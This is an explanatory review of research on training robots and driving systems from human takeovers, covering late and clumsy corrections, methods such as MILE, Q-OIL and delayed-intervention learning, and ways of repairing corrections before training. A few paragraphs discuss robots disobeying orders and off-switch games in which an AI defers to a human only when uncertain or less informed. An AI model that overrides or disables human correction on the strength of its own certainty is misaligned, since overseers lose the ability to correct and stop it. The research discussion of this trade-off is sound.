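A learner that ignores a person's biases can end up with a less accurate view of their values than it started with. Chan and colleagues sometimes found this when a learner treated simulated people as noisily rational, though they had biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism or overconfidence about their control over chance events. In one case, a short-sighted person went to a small reward nearby because they didn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The learner inferred that they valued the small reward nearly as much as the larger one. A driver who swerves towards a cyclist they haven't seen could mislead a learner in the same way.

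Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can help a learner that models it correctly. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge between two others, and the simulated driver had one of four sets of values. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their values, so their behaviour gave the learner only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.386. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. Their behaviour gave the learner 0.696 units, about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

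Late takeovers might be informative for a similar reason. A driver with 100 metres to spare can both stop gently and stay in the lane, so their response doesn't show which matters more to them. With 30 metres left, they may have to choose between braking very hard and swerving onto the verge. But the learner can use this choice only if it has data on how late the driver was and what they had seen. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner given the type of bias but not its exact strength often did better than one using the noisy-rational model. But the learner needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

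Delay is one of the easier biases to describe mathematically. *Inverse Delayed Reinforcement Learning* (2024) handles a constant delay by adding context to the situation s. Given the 2.5-second delay in the queue example, a learner could calculate that the driver needed to brake at only 2 m/s² when the car should have started braking, and infer the right k.

Eriksson and Stanton's simulator experiment showed that real delays vary widely, and in a human-initiated takeover there is no request to start timing from. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out that some small errors become apparent only once they have accumulated, so it may be unclear when the person should have acted.

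### The decision to step in and the action that follows

A takeover provides two pieces of evidence. The person stepped in, which suggests that they didn't like what the system was doing or was about to do. They then steered or braked in a particular way, which suggests what they wanted instead. Clumsiness affects only what the person does after stepping in. Lateness affects both, but even a late takeover suggests that the person objected to the system's behavior.

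Korkmaz and Bıyık model both parts in *MILE*. A person supervising a robot compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and is more likely to step in if the difference is large:

P(step in | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Here a is the action the person would take, a′ is an action they think the robot might take, E is the average over those possible robot actions, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If c is 1, the person steps in 98% of the time when their own action is worth three units more than what they expect from the robot, 50% of the time when it is worth one unit more, and 16% of the time when the two are equally good.

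The formula uses the person's expectation because they have to decide before the robot moves. It also accounts for the stakes. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a robot is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop, and people are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic.

MILE uses the noisy-rational model for what the person does after stepping in. Training adjusts the robot's policy and its estimate of the person's expectations together, so that they predict both when people take over and how they act. It treats moments when nobody steps in as evidence that the robot was doing well enough. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested this on a real robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through a hole. The arm succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of training, with three recordings per round. In a study with ten people, MILE also predicted takeovers better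 than an ordinary neural network.

MILE can explain why people put up with small errors, but it doesn't fully account for lateness. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it models only the current situation, so it leaves out people who wait to see whether the robot will recover. They also assume that people know what the robot is going to do. The drivers on the test track who hit an inflatable car had seen it and expected their own car to avoid it. A learner built on the assumption that they knew it wouldn't would infer from their inaction that they didn't mind a collision. If the learner used their actual expectation instead, the difference in value between taking over and not taking over would be about zero, and their inaction would be no evidence about their values.

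Experiments confirm that people's decisions depend on more than the current situation. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), 120 people supervised a robot arm that placed shapes into holes, and corrected it 3,585 times. A model that followed seven features of the robot's movement over time, such as whether it was heading straight for the target, predicted takeovers better than one that used only the movement's efficiency. Many people waited until the robot had almost finished. In earlier work with the same participants, the researchers found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. The decision to step in therefore reflects more than how bad the robot's behaviour was.

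The timing was useful mainly at the start of a correction. It helped to infer where the person wanted the shape to go when combined with where they first grabbed the arm and which way they pushed. Timing made the inference worse when Wang and colleagues included the very latest corrections, and it added nothing once the person had let go, because the arm was usually at the target by then.

A learner could interpret the action itself more cautiously, by assuming only that it was better than what it replaced. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) does this with 876 corrections from the same experiment. In the queue example, the learner would conclude that the driver prefers braking at 4 m/s² to hitting the queue. Almost anyone would, so the learner avoids the eightfold error but learns very little about comfort.

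Wang and Fitzgerald trained one value function on these comparisons and another on the timing, assuming that the person's opinion of the robot's behaviour kept falling until they stepped in. Together, the two functions inferred people's goals and predicted takeovers better than a version of MILE that the researchers had adapted to learn values. They have not yet used the functions to train a robot. Even the cautious assumption can be false, because a driver may make things worse by swerving into the path of a cyclist they hadn't seen.

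### How to discount clumsiness but keep the objection

If people's actions after taking over from an AI are unreliable, it seems sensible for a system to give them less weight, but it may also give less weight to the person's objection.

Milli and colleagues examined this trade-off with a robot that can either follow a person's orders or act on what it has inferred about their values. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is correct, the robot serves them better by sometimes disobeying. The more often the person is wrong, the more there is to gain from disobeying in the long run. In their examples, a car should give way to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

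The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too rarely, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed too often but still did well. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend making robots err on the side of obedience for now.

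Data from a takeover is especially likely to lack relevant information, because people often step in when the system has overlooked something. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a cyclist the car hasn't detected. The cyclist is missing from the car's record, so the swerve appears to have no purpose. A learner that assumes steering is clumsy after a takeover will treat the swerve as a mistake and still rate the original path as acceptable.

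The learner can avoid this by weighting the takeover and the steering that follows it separately. It can assign a low β to the first few seconds of steering and still count the takeover as evidence. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the car's plan was unacceptable to the driver, and that drivers step in 80% of the time when a plan is unacceptable and 5% of the time when it is fine. The takeover multiplies the odds by 16, which raises the probability to 64%, even if the learner ignores how the driver then steered. If the learner dismisses the whole episode as noise, the probability stays at 10%.

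Some evidence suggests that the decision to step in deserves this extra weight. The Porsche commuters rarely intervened by accident and often did so out of personal preference, so stepping in may show that the driver disliked what the car was doing, not that it was dangerous. A dislike is still useful for learning what people value. The action that follows is less dependable. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their fully trained robot policy favored different actions from those its supervisors had taken in the same situations, possibly because the supervisors had another strategy in mind. They recommend using corrections as loose guidance.

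How much a system should defer to a person also depends on what each knows. Researchers study this with the off-switch game, in which an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a rational AI always defers to a human who is better informed than it is and never to one who is less informed. A driver who has just looked up from a phone fits neither case, because they know less than the car about most of the traffic but may have seen something it missed.

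*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that if the human makes mistakes, the AI will leave its off switch working only if it remains uncertain about what the human wants. This makes the bias from late takeovers more serious, because a learner that had become certain from 10,000 late recordings that drivers like to brake hard would have less reason to defer to a driver who objected.

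## How much worse are corrections than ordinary demonstrations?

In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, people's corrections were clearly worse than demonstrations. On average, after an action in a correction, the arm needed about three times as long to finish its task as it would have after the best action, compared with about twice as long after an action in a demonstration. Corrections that begin late also make worse training data, even if every action in them is right. But adding corrections often improves a system more than adding the same number of demonstrations, because corrections come from situations where the system fails.

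### Scoring each action

Teegavarapu and colleagues ran the experiment with eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely. The arm was learning three tasks by reinforcement learning, which means it tried out actions and adjusted its policy to earn more reward. It earned reward only for completing the task. Participants watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls movement in three dimensions. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people were in control for about 40,000.

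The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task and estimated the value Q*(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. A reward of 1 that arrives n steps later is worth γⁿ now, where γ is a number slightly below 1. From the value of an action, they could therefore work out n(s, a), the number of steps the arm would still need. The score divides this by the number of steps after the best action, a*:

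score = n(s, a) / n(s, a*)

If the arm could finish in 20 steps after the best action but needs 40 after the person's action, the score is 2. The reference policy scores 1 by definition. Corrections averaged 3.16 and demonstrations 1.91. Demonstrations were also far from perfect, but corrections added more than twice as much time (2.16 times the minimum, compared with 0.91).

Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured how much closer each unbroken stretch of human control brought the arm to completing the task. Suppose a person takes over with 60 steps to go, and after 20 steps of control, 50 remain. The arm has made half a step of progress per step, whereas the reference policy would make one. In 83.0% of the stretches, people made less than one step of progress per step. In 30.1%, the arm ended up further from completing the task than it started. The person's action was better than the robot's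 in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so some people barely did better than chance.

The order of the scores is more trustworthy than their exact size. A robot that is 50 steps from finishing and wastes one step has 51 to go, for a score of only 1.02. An average of 3.16 requires some actions that waste many steps, such as dropping the object, or actions near the goal, where a few extra steps are a large share of the total. Errors in the estimated values can also raise the scores. If γ is 0.99, undervaluing an action by 10% adds about ten steps to its estimated time. When the best action would finish the task in five steps, that error alone produces a score of about 3.

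Such errors affect demonstrations too, but probably less, because corrections happen in unusual situations where the value estimates are based on less data. The estimates may also be too low when a person grasps the object from a different side than the reference policy would, even if both ways work. However, corrections scored worse than demonstrations for every participant, so the difference doesn't come from one or two clumsy people.

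The scores may not apply to driving, because a supervisor has time to think when a robot arm stalls, and stays alert when the arm is still learning and often fails.

### When people stepped in

Participants tended to step in after the arm had stopped making progress, and the researchers built a simulated supervisor that does the same. It is more likely to take over if the estimated value has risen too little, or fallen, over the last few steps. On recordings the researchers had set aside, this rule flagged 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on how bad the robot's current action was.

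Only 17.5% of the moments that the progress rule flagged were real interventions, compared with 8.4% for random guessing, so much of the timing remains unexplained. The rule still ranked six training methods in the same order as the results from four people who supervised a simulated arm as it learned by each method. The rule based on the current action ranked them differently and favoured HG-DAgger, which copies every correction. Testing a method with a simulated supervisor that reacts promptly to each bad action can therefore make the method look better than it is.

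### Using corrections as suggestions

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose that a robot should try the actions people take in corrections without assuming that they are right. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for every action a person takes during an intervention. The bonus makes the robot more likely to try similar actions, and the task reward determines whether it keeps doing them.

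A simple bonus for each step of human control would teach the robot to make mistakes that people correct, because reinforcement learning also gives credit to the actions that led up to a reward. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per step and completing the task earns 1. A mistake that leads to a 20-step correction could then receive credit for up to about 1.8 in bonuses, more than the robot gets for completing the task.

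Q-OIL avoids this by learning two sets of values:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_bonus(s, a) ← r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, b is the bonus (zero unless a person chose the action), and s′ and a′ are the next situation and the policy's action in it. The robot uses Q_bonus to choose actions. But both formulas use Q_task for the value of later steps, and Q_task contains no bonuses, so a mistake gets no credit for the bonus on the correction that follows. As the robot improves and people step in less, the bonus has less influence. The algorithm also includes a weak incentive to imitate people's corrections directly.

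In simulations, keeping the values separate made the algorithm work about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. Without the separation, success fell as the bonus grew. On a real robot arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL had success rates 10–50% higher than other methods on three tasks and needed almost 30% less human effort.

The researchers also used it to improve a large pretrained model that controls two arms. The robot fully completed a task with a bottle and a backpack in 15 of 30 trials, compared with none for a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections. It poured coffee beans into a beaker in seven of ten trials, compared with three for the other method. People controlled the robot for 18.1% of the training steps on the backpack task and 10.7% on the pouring task, compared with 25.2% and 23.8% for the other method.

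Another simulation varied only the supervisor's skill, so it gives more direct evidence that poor corrections do harm. When the supervisor was a policy that always succeeded, HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL. Q-OIL's lead was largest with supervisors that succeeded only 42–58% of the time. Both methods did worse with these supervisors than with the perfect one, but Q-OIL's performance fell less.

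Differences between real operators may matter in the same way. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps per successful attempt at the Push-T task, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. After an hour of training, HG-DAgger succeeded 63% of the time on average, but the lower end of its confidence interval could drop to 40%. The paper's own method stayed at around 74%. Each method had only one training run per operator, so this is weak evidence about how much skill matters.

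### What lateness costs

Even faultless corrections teach less if they start late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek tested this with a simulated humanoid robot. People can't control such a robot well enough, so a trained policy acted as the expert. It took over when the learner's recent errors added up to more than a threshold α:

c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_w, a_w) > α

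Each c is the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's, and w is the number of recent steps that count. If c is 0.1 at every step, an expert with a threshold of 1 takes over after just over 10 steps, and one with a threshold of 2 after just over 20. A single large enough error triggers a takeover immediately.

The researchers trained the humanoid with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size.

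| Intervention delay | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 | 194 |
| Average | 3714 | 310 |
| High | 3343 | 323 |

High delay lowered the reward by 20% compared with low delay and roughly tripled the rate at which runs ended early. The expert acted equally well in every dataset but in different situations, so clumsiness can't explain the difference. An expert who takes over late shows how to save a robot that is about to fall, rather than how to correct a slight lean. A policy trained only on late corrections may never learn to avoid the lean.

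However, the experiment varied the expert's tolerance for errors, not the delay itself. An expert with a high threshold acts late but also never corrects some small errors, which may account for part of the loss. Real supervisors also miss errors for reasons that have little to do with their size. The experiment is good evidence that lateness matters, but the 20% figure doesn't apply to cars.

### Learning from the delay

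If engineers know roughly how late a correction was, they can use it to work out where the mistake began. Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, asks the supervisor to rate each takeover afterwards:

1. The system made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to fail unless the supervisor acted immediately.
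4. It had already crashed, or the supervisor took over too late to prevent failure.

The method uses these ratings to learn a cost for each action. Suppose one stretch of driving ended in a takeover with a rating of 3, while the supervisor let another stretch continue at a time when they would have stepped in at level 2. The stretch with the takeover was probably worse. If C₁ is the total estimated cost of that stretch and C₂ is the total for the other, the model's probability that C₁ belongs to the worse stretch is

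P = e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂)

With totals of 3 and 1, P is 88%. Training adjusts the cost of each action to make the known comparisons as probable as possible. Over many comparisons, actions that often precede takeovers get high costs, even if they happened long before the person stepped in. The researchers also added random noise to expert actions and trained the model to assign higher costs to larger deviations. The final policy copies the corrections and avoids high-cost actions in all the recorded situations, including those before the takeover.

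Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human supervisors in a simple two-dimensional driving simulator. The table shows the share of runs that ended early, for instance because the car crashed or left the road. Expert Intervention Learning, the method by Spencer and colleagues, treats a short stretch before each takeover as bad.

| Environment | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning | Learning from Delayed Interventions |
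|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Roundabout | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Intersection | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

On the highway, cars trained with the new method travelled 928 units on average, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger, but drove slightly slower. Expert Intervention Learning did worst there, probably because it treated some mistakes made before late takeovers as good driving. The improvement was much smaller at the intersection, where the new method completed the task about as often as HG-DAgger (51% compared with 52%).

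These comparisons don't show how much of HG-DAgger's failure on the highway was due to late takeovers, because no group had prompt takeovers. The new method also had information that HG-DAgger didn't use, including extra runs without a supervisor. Its termination rate on the highway rose to 0.50 without those runs and to 0.58 with much less accurate delay ratings, still well below 0.85.

Trained on high-delay data, the humanoid earned a reward of 3863 with the new method and 3344 with HG-DAgger. The improvement closes more than 60% of the gap between HG-DAgger's rewards with high-delay and low-delay data, which is a rough estimate of how much of the loss from lateness the method can recover. But the method is based on the assumption that people act optimally once they are in control, so it doesn't correct for a driver who takes over late and then oversteers.

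### Are the first seconds to blame?

Neither experiment shows that the start of a correction is its worst part. Teegavarapu and colleagues averaged over whole corrections, and the humanoid experiment used a simulated expert that had no clumsy first seconds. A direct test would train one policy on complete corrections and another on the same corrections without their first few seconds. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

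The closest evidence comes from *ROVE* (2026), a paper by researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities, who trained a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. The operator wore a virtual reality headset and a motion-capture system, and matched their pose to the robot's as closely as possible before taking over. Even skilled operators hesitated after taking over, pulled the robot's hand back or needed time to adapt. The researchers call this the adaptation stage, and they call the part in which the operator makes real progress the recovery stage.

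The researchers' learner estimates the robot's prospects at each moment and favours actions that improve them. To mark what led to failure, they add a large penalty at one point in each intervention. When they moved the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to the moment of the takeover, the learner treated the operator's hesitant movements as part of the recovery, and the robot's success rate at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%.

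This fits the idea that the first seconds are harmful, but the researchers tested each version only 20 times, and the result was 13 successes against 10. They also left the adaptation stage in the training data and changed only how the learner valued it. HG-DAgger, which copied every action in the interventions, is a clearer warning. It did worse on both tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot often moved hesitantly.

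*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), by contrast, compared ways of choosing training examples from corrections and got the best performance by taking more of them from just after the person stepped in. This made the robot react faster and more accurately. In this system, the person corrects the robot by pushing a handle on it, so they don't have to match its pose first. The start of a correction can then be the most useful part, because it shows how to respond to the error. Taking extra examples from both before and after the takeover worked less well, perhaps because the earlier ones include moments when the robot was already starting to fail.

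Other researchers have discarded different parts of the recording. When *ValueFormer* (2026) trains a model to detect failures, it leaves out the data from 5 to 1.5 seconds before a takeover, because it is unclear whether the robot was already failing. *RaC* (2025) ends each recording as soon as the person finishes the correction. In simulation, robots trained this way improved more with added data than robots trained on recordings that continued after the hand-back.

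Some poor corrections also have more to do with the controls than with the takeover. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) tested operators who were already in control of a robot hand at the start, which removed the difficulty of the switch. Operators' completion times still differed by 18.0 seconds with ordinary remote control, compared with 5.6 seconds with controls designed for corrections. Cutting the first seconds from a recording wouldn't fix this problem, because it lasts throughout the recording.

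### Why flawed corrections can still help

Corrections cover situations that ordinary demonstrations tend to miss, so even a mediocre correction can teach a policy more than another good example of something it already does well.

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of data on eight tasks, such as hanging up a mug and making microwave popcorn. The original policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Training with 100 extra demonstrations raised this by 32.7 percentage points, while training with 100 recordings that included corrections raised it by 68.3 points. On a simulated task of opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the original policy succeeded 39.6% of the time. Extra demonstrations reduced this to 30.4%, while corrections raised it to 90.0%.

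In the two simulated tasks, people decided when to step in but a program performed the correction, so the movements were free of human clumsiness. Corrections had a similar advantage on the six tasks where people corrected real robots, with average success of 95%, compared with 63% for extra demonstrations. Corrections also needed less human control than the comparison suggests, because the robot performed part of each recording itself, though someone had to supervise it throughout.

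These corrections were probably better than most. Operators held small replicas of the robot's arms, which moved with the robot while the policy was in control, so their hands were already in the right position when they took over. On one robot, control also shifted gradually from the policy to the person over two seconds. This may be why HG-DAgger worked so well for Ai and colleagues even though it had made the humanoid in *ROVE* worse.

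They also collected the corrections in four rounds and retrained the policy after each. In the two simulations, success rates were 3.6 and 10.0 points higher than when they collected all the corrections while running the original policy. Corrections are therefore most useful when they address the current policy's mistakes.

Corrections can't simply replace demonstrations, though. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 629 failures of a single robot policy in simulation. An operator took over from moments around the start of some of these failures. The researchers kept 2,400 successful corrections and used 2,320 of them for training. They tested each new policy from other failures and from normal starting positions. The three further-trained policies in the table received the same number of training updates.

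| Further training | Recovered from a failure | Succeeded from a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Corrections | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Equal mix of both | 45.3% | 27.5% |

More training on demonstrations hardly helped the robot recover, so the improvement came from the corrections, not from longer training. Corrections beat demonstrations by 29.4 points (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 44.7). But when the robot trained only on corrections, its success rate from a normal start fell by about two thirds, partly because it copied the slow movements of an operator using a SpaceMouse. It often ran out of time, and 59 of its 61 successes took at least 10% longer than an average demonstration. Mixing in demonstrations reduced the loss, but by much less under a stricter time limit.

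Li and colleagues also gave a learner the robot's failed attempts and had it estimate which actions were most valuable. That learner recovered from 53.5% of failures, not clearly better than the 51.9% from copying corrections. Q-OIL's advantage over imitation may therefore depend on letting the robot try out actions while it learns, which this learner couldn't do.

The researchers chose when each takeover began, and the operator started from a restored simulation, so the experiment doesn't test lateness or surprise. They also excluded unsuccessful corrections, and all the corrections came from one person. Recordings from ordinary driving aren't controlled or filtered this way, and they include late and unnecessary takeovers. Even so, when Ren and colleagues trained a deployed driving model to copy such recordings without repairing them, its success rate in difficult simulated scenarios rose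 from 70.87% to 75.30%.

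## Can flawed corrections be repaired before training?

Engineers can undo much of the harm from late corrections, but they have made less progress with clumsy driving and needless takeovers. The clearest evidence comes from a driving model already in use on public roads, which passed 71% of a set of difficult simulated tests before further training, 75% after training on drivers' corrections as recorded, and 82% after training on repaired ones. Repairing a recording usually means moving the person's response earlier. Other methods leave the recording unchanged but adjust how much weight each part gets in training.

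### Moving the response back in time

A policy that copies a recording of a late takeover also copies the error the system made before the driver took over. An engineer who knows how long the driver delayed can replace the actions recorded during the delay with the ones the driver should have taken.

Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) repaired corrections before training with a rule they call Backtracking, described in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*. They wrote that no earlier method of learning from interventions had allowed for the expert's reaction time. Their software stores the last M steps of driving. When the expert takes over, the rule treats the system's action M steps earlier as correct and fills in the steps since then by interpolating between that action and the expert's first one.

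Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The car was going straight four steps before the takeover, and the expert's first input is 0.4. With linear interpolation, the steering over the five steps becomes 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At four steps per second, the recording now shows a gradual turn that starts almost a second before the expert touched the wheel.

The rule relies heavily on that first input. If a startled driver jerks the wheel to 0.8, the earlier steps become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the repair spreads the driver's mistake over a longer stretch. M also has to match the delay. If it is too small, some of the car's error stays in the training data, and if it is too large, the rule overwrites good driving. Bi and colleagues call their approximation a heuristic.

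They also tried to make the policy less sensitive to delay. Drivers who react promptly and drivers who react late take different paths back to the middle of the lane, but they end up in much the same place. The upper level of the policy therefore predicts where the car should be k steps later, and the lower level chooses the steering and braking to get there. Of the five values they tried, k = 5 (1.25 seconds) worked best, because the target still reflects the delay when the horizon is shorter, and the right controls for reaching it are harder to predict when the horizon is longer.

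In a simulated town with 80 other vehicles, cars trained with both ideas drove furthest before the expert had to step in. Bi and colleagues present these results mostly as graphs. An automatic controller acted as the expert and chose the steering, and a human took over from it only when the car was stuck, so the experiment is weak evidence about the delays of ordinary drivers.

### Choosing among several repaired paths

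A fixed shift can't suit every takeover, because delays vary and some takeovers have no error behind them. Ren and colleagues generate many possible repairs for each takeover recorded by their production cars and train a second neural network, the scorer, to choose among them. For each moment in the six seconds before a takeover, their method works as follows:

1. It makes five copies of the recorded path in which the driver's correction begins 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier.
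2. It adds the driving model's own 32 plans for that moment, along with three randomly stretched or compressed versions of each.
3. The scorer rates every candidate, given what the car's sensors recorded.
4. The best candidate replaces the recorded path if its score is higher by more than 0.1. Otherwise the recorded path stays.

If p(s) is the car's position s seconds from now, a path shifted by Δ seconds is p(s + Δ) − p(Δ). Subtracting p(Δ) makes the path start at the car's current position. If the takeover is three seconds away and Δ is 2, the driver's response begins one second into the shifted path.

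This formula doesn't ensure that the shifted path stays on the road. At 10 m/s, a right turn that starts two seconds early starts 20 metres before the junction. Some shifted paths left the drivable area in two of Ren and colleagues' four illustrated examples, a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp. The method discards a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s or its heading by more than 30 degrees. These checks don't test whether a path crosses a kerb, so the scorer has to reject the ones that do.

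A shifted correction is also as abrupt as the original. In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped queue 100 metres away, and the driver takes over 2.5 seconds late and brakes at 4 m/s² over the last 50 metres. If the same braking starts 2.5 seconds earlier, the car stops 50 metres short of the queue. The driver would have preferred to brake at 2 m/s² all the way. None of the shifted paths does this, although one of the model's own plans might.

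The scorer is hard to train because nobody drove the alternative paths, so their outcomes are unknown. During normal driving and after a takeover, the scorer learns to favour the candidate closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, this objective has only a tenth of its usual weight, and a second one lowers the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives. Training therefore uses the takeover as evidence against the recorded path, but not as evidence for any particular alternative.

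Ren and colleagues tested the retrained models in scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The table converts their success rates into numbers of tests passed.

| Situation | Tests | Deployed model | Trained on corrections as recorded | Trained on repaired corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
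| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

Copying the recordings without repair helped overall but made the car slightly worse when another vehicle cut in. Late braking may be especially harmful there, but the difference was five tests and could be chance. With repair, results improved in every category. In one test, the deployed model braked at no more than about 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained model braked sooner, reached about 3.8 m/s² and nearly stopped.

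Variations on the method show that the repair has to be selective. The standard version replaced 34% of the recorded paths before takeovers. Removing the six-second limit and the required margin of 0.1 raised that share to 78% and lowered the success rate from 81.4% to 79.4%.

The longest shifts seem to matter most. The success rate was 75.3% with shifts of only 0.5 seconds and 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds. Adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5%, which would make sense if many drivers were at least two seconds late. Without the randomly varied plans, the shifted paths gave a success rate of only 73.2%, but using five variations of each plan instead of three lowered the rate from 81.5% to 78.6%. Ren and colleagues give a single figure for each version, so some of these differences may come from chance variation in training.

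A car that brakes for no reason could also pass the tests, because other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, and the checks that Ren and colleagues describe are mainly for collisions. The results are therefore good evidence that repair makes the model safer in difficult scenes, but not that it stops the model from learning from needless takeovers. The method also treats everything the driver does after the takeover as good driving, so it would copy a driver who oversteers in the first few seconds.

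### Softening a correction as well as moving it

Schwager and colleagues stretch a correction instead of shifting it, which makes it gentler as well as earlier. Their 2026 experiment used a simulated version of the Porsche speed-control system. The algorithm stretches each use of the pedals backwards along the road to allow for the driver's delay. It then averages the result with the system's own speed profile to allow for overreaction. Schwager and colleagues took the idea of compensating for delay from Bi and colleagues and from Expert Intervention Learning.

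If an intervention ends at position dₙ, the algorithm moves each earlier position d to

d′ = d − 0.5(dₙ − d)

For an intervention from 500 to 600 metres along the route, the end stays at 600 metres, the midpoint moves from 550 to 525, and the start moves from 500 to 450.

Suppose the system slows steadily from 80 km/h at 450 metres to 65 km/h at 600 metres. The driver wants to slow down later, so they press the accelerator at 500 metres, when the car is at 75 km/h. The car reaches 84 km/h at 550 metres and is at 81 km/h at 600 metres.

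Stretching puts the driver's 75 km/h at 450 metres, where the car was doing 80. To avoid a sudden jump, the algorithm adds 5 km/h at that point and steadily reduces the addition to zero at 600 metres. It then takes the average.

| Position | System's speed | Driver's speed after stretching | New speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 m | 80 km/h | 80 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 525 m | 72.5 km/h | 86.5 km/h | 79.5 km/h |
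| 600 m | 65 km/h | 81 km/h | 73 km/h |

The new profile keeps the car at about 80 km/h until 525 metres and then slows it down, without the burst of acceleration. A filter smooths what remains. The algorithm can move the start of an intervention back by no more than three seconds of driving, or about 67 metres at 80 km/h, and it stretches the intervention less near sharp bends.

Averaging also makes the system slow to learn. If the system drives at 60 km/h where the driver wants 80, and the driver corrects it to 80 each time, its speed on the next three drives will be 70, 75 and 77.5 km/h. One participant in the experiment had to intervene repeatedly at two places where the speed limit rose.

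The 43 participants, all regular users of driver assistance, drove a 4.5-kilometre rural route in a moving simulator, first with the ordinary system and then with one that learned from their interventions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the ordinary system's speed profile 3.06 on average and the learning system's 4.14, and 40 of the 43 rated the learning system's higher. The share of driving time with an intervention in effect fell from 54.7% to 23.0%.

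These results show that drivers liked a system that learned from them, but they don't show that the repairs were the reason. Everyone used the ordinary system first, so they knew the route better by the time they tried the one that learned. Nobody tried a system that copied their interventions exactly. The ordinary system also discarded every adjustment between drives, so a system that only saved them might have done as well.

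One result suggests that repair is sometimes unnecessary. Drivers could also change the target speed with a lever, and the algorithm copied these changes without stretching or averaging them. The share of the drive during which such a change was in effect fell by 69%, from 39.8% to 12.4%, while pedal use fell by 46%, from 22.3% to 12.0%. The two reductions aren't fully comparable, because a constant speed on a straight road is easier to copy than a press of the accelerator, and because the researchers counted only new changes to the target speed for the learning system.

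Averaging the driver's correction with the system's own behaviour is suitable for preferences but would be dangerous in an emergency. In the example of the stopped queue, the system would have reached the queue at 20 m/s, while the driver stopped in time. The average of the two speeds is 10 m/s, so the car would crash at 36 km/h. Schwager and colleagues intend the algorithm only for voluntary interventions when no traffic is involved.

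### When the correction is flawless but late

Human corrections are often both late and clumsy, which makes it hard to measure the harm from lateness alone. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a simulated expert with complete information about the traffic. Their method, TakeVLA, trains a driving model that first writes a short instruction, such as to slow down for a car ahead, and then plans a path that follows it.

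The expert takes over just before a predicted collision, when the model fails to slow down within half a second of when the expert would, or when the car is stuck because it missed a chance to change lanes. The expert then drives for 2.5 seconds.

To teach the model to act sooner, Gao and colleagues also label the second before each takeover. The expert hasn't yet done any steering or braking to copy, so the label is a written instruction based on the reason for the coming takeover. For example, "Decelerate to stay behind" another vehicle becomes an instruction to stop now and avoid a collision. The model has already learned to match its driving to its instructions, so a more urgent instruction should make it brake earlier.

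Each row of the table adds one element to the training in the row above.

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed without a violation | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| + expert's corrections | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| + more urgent instructions | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
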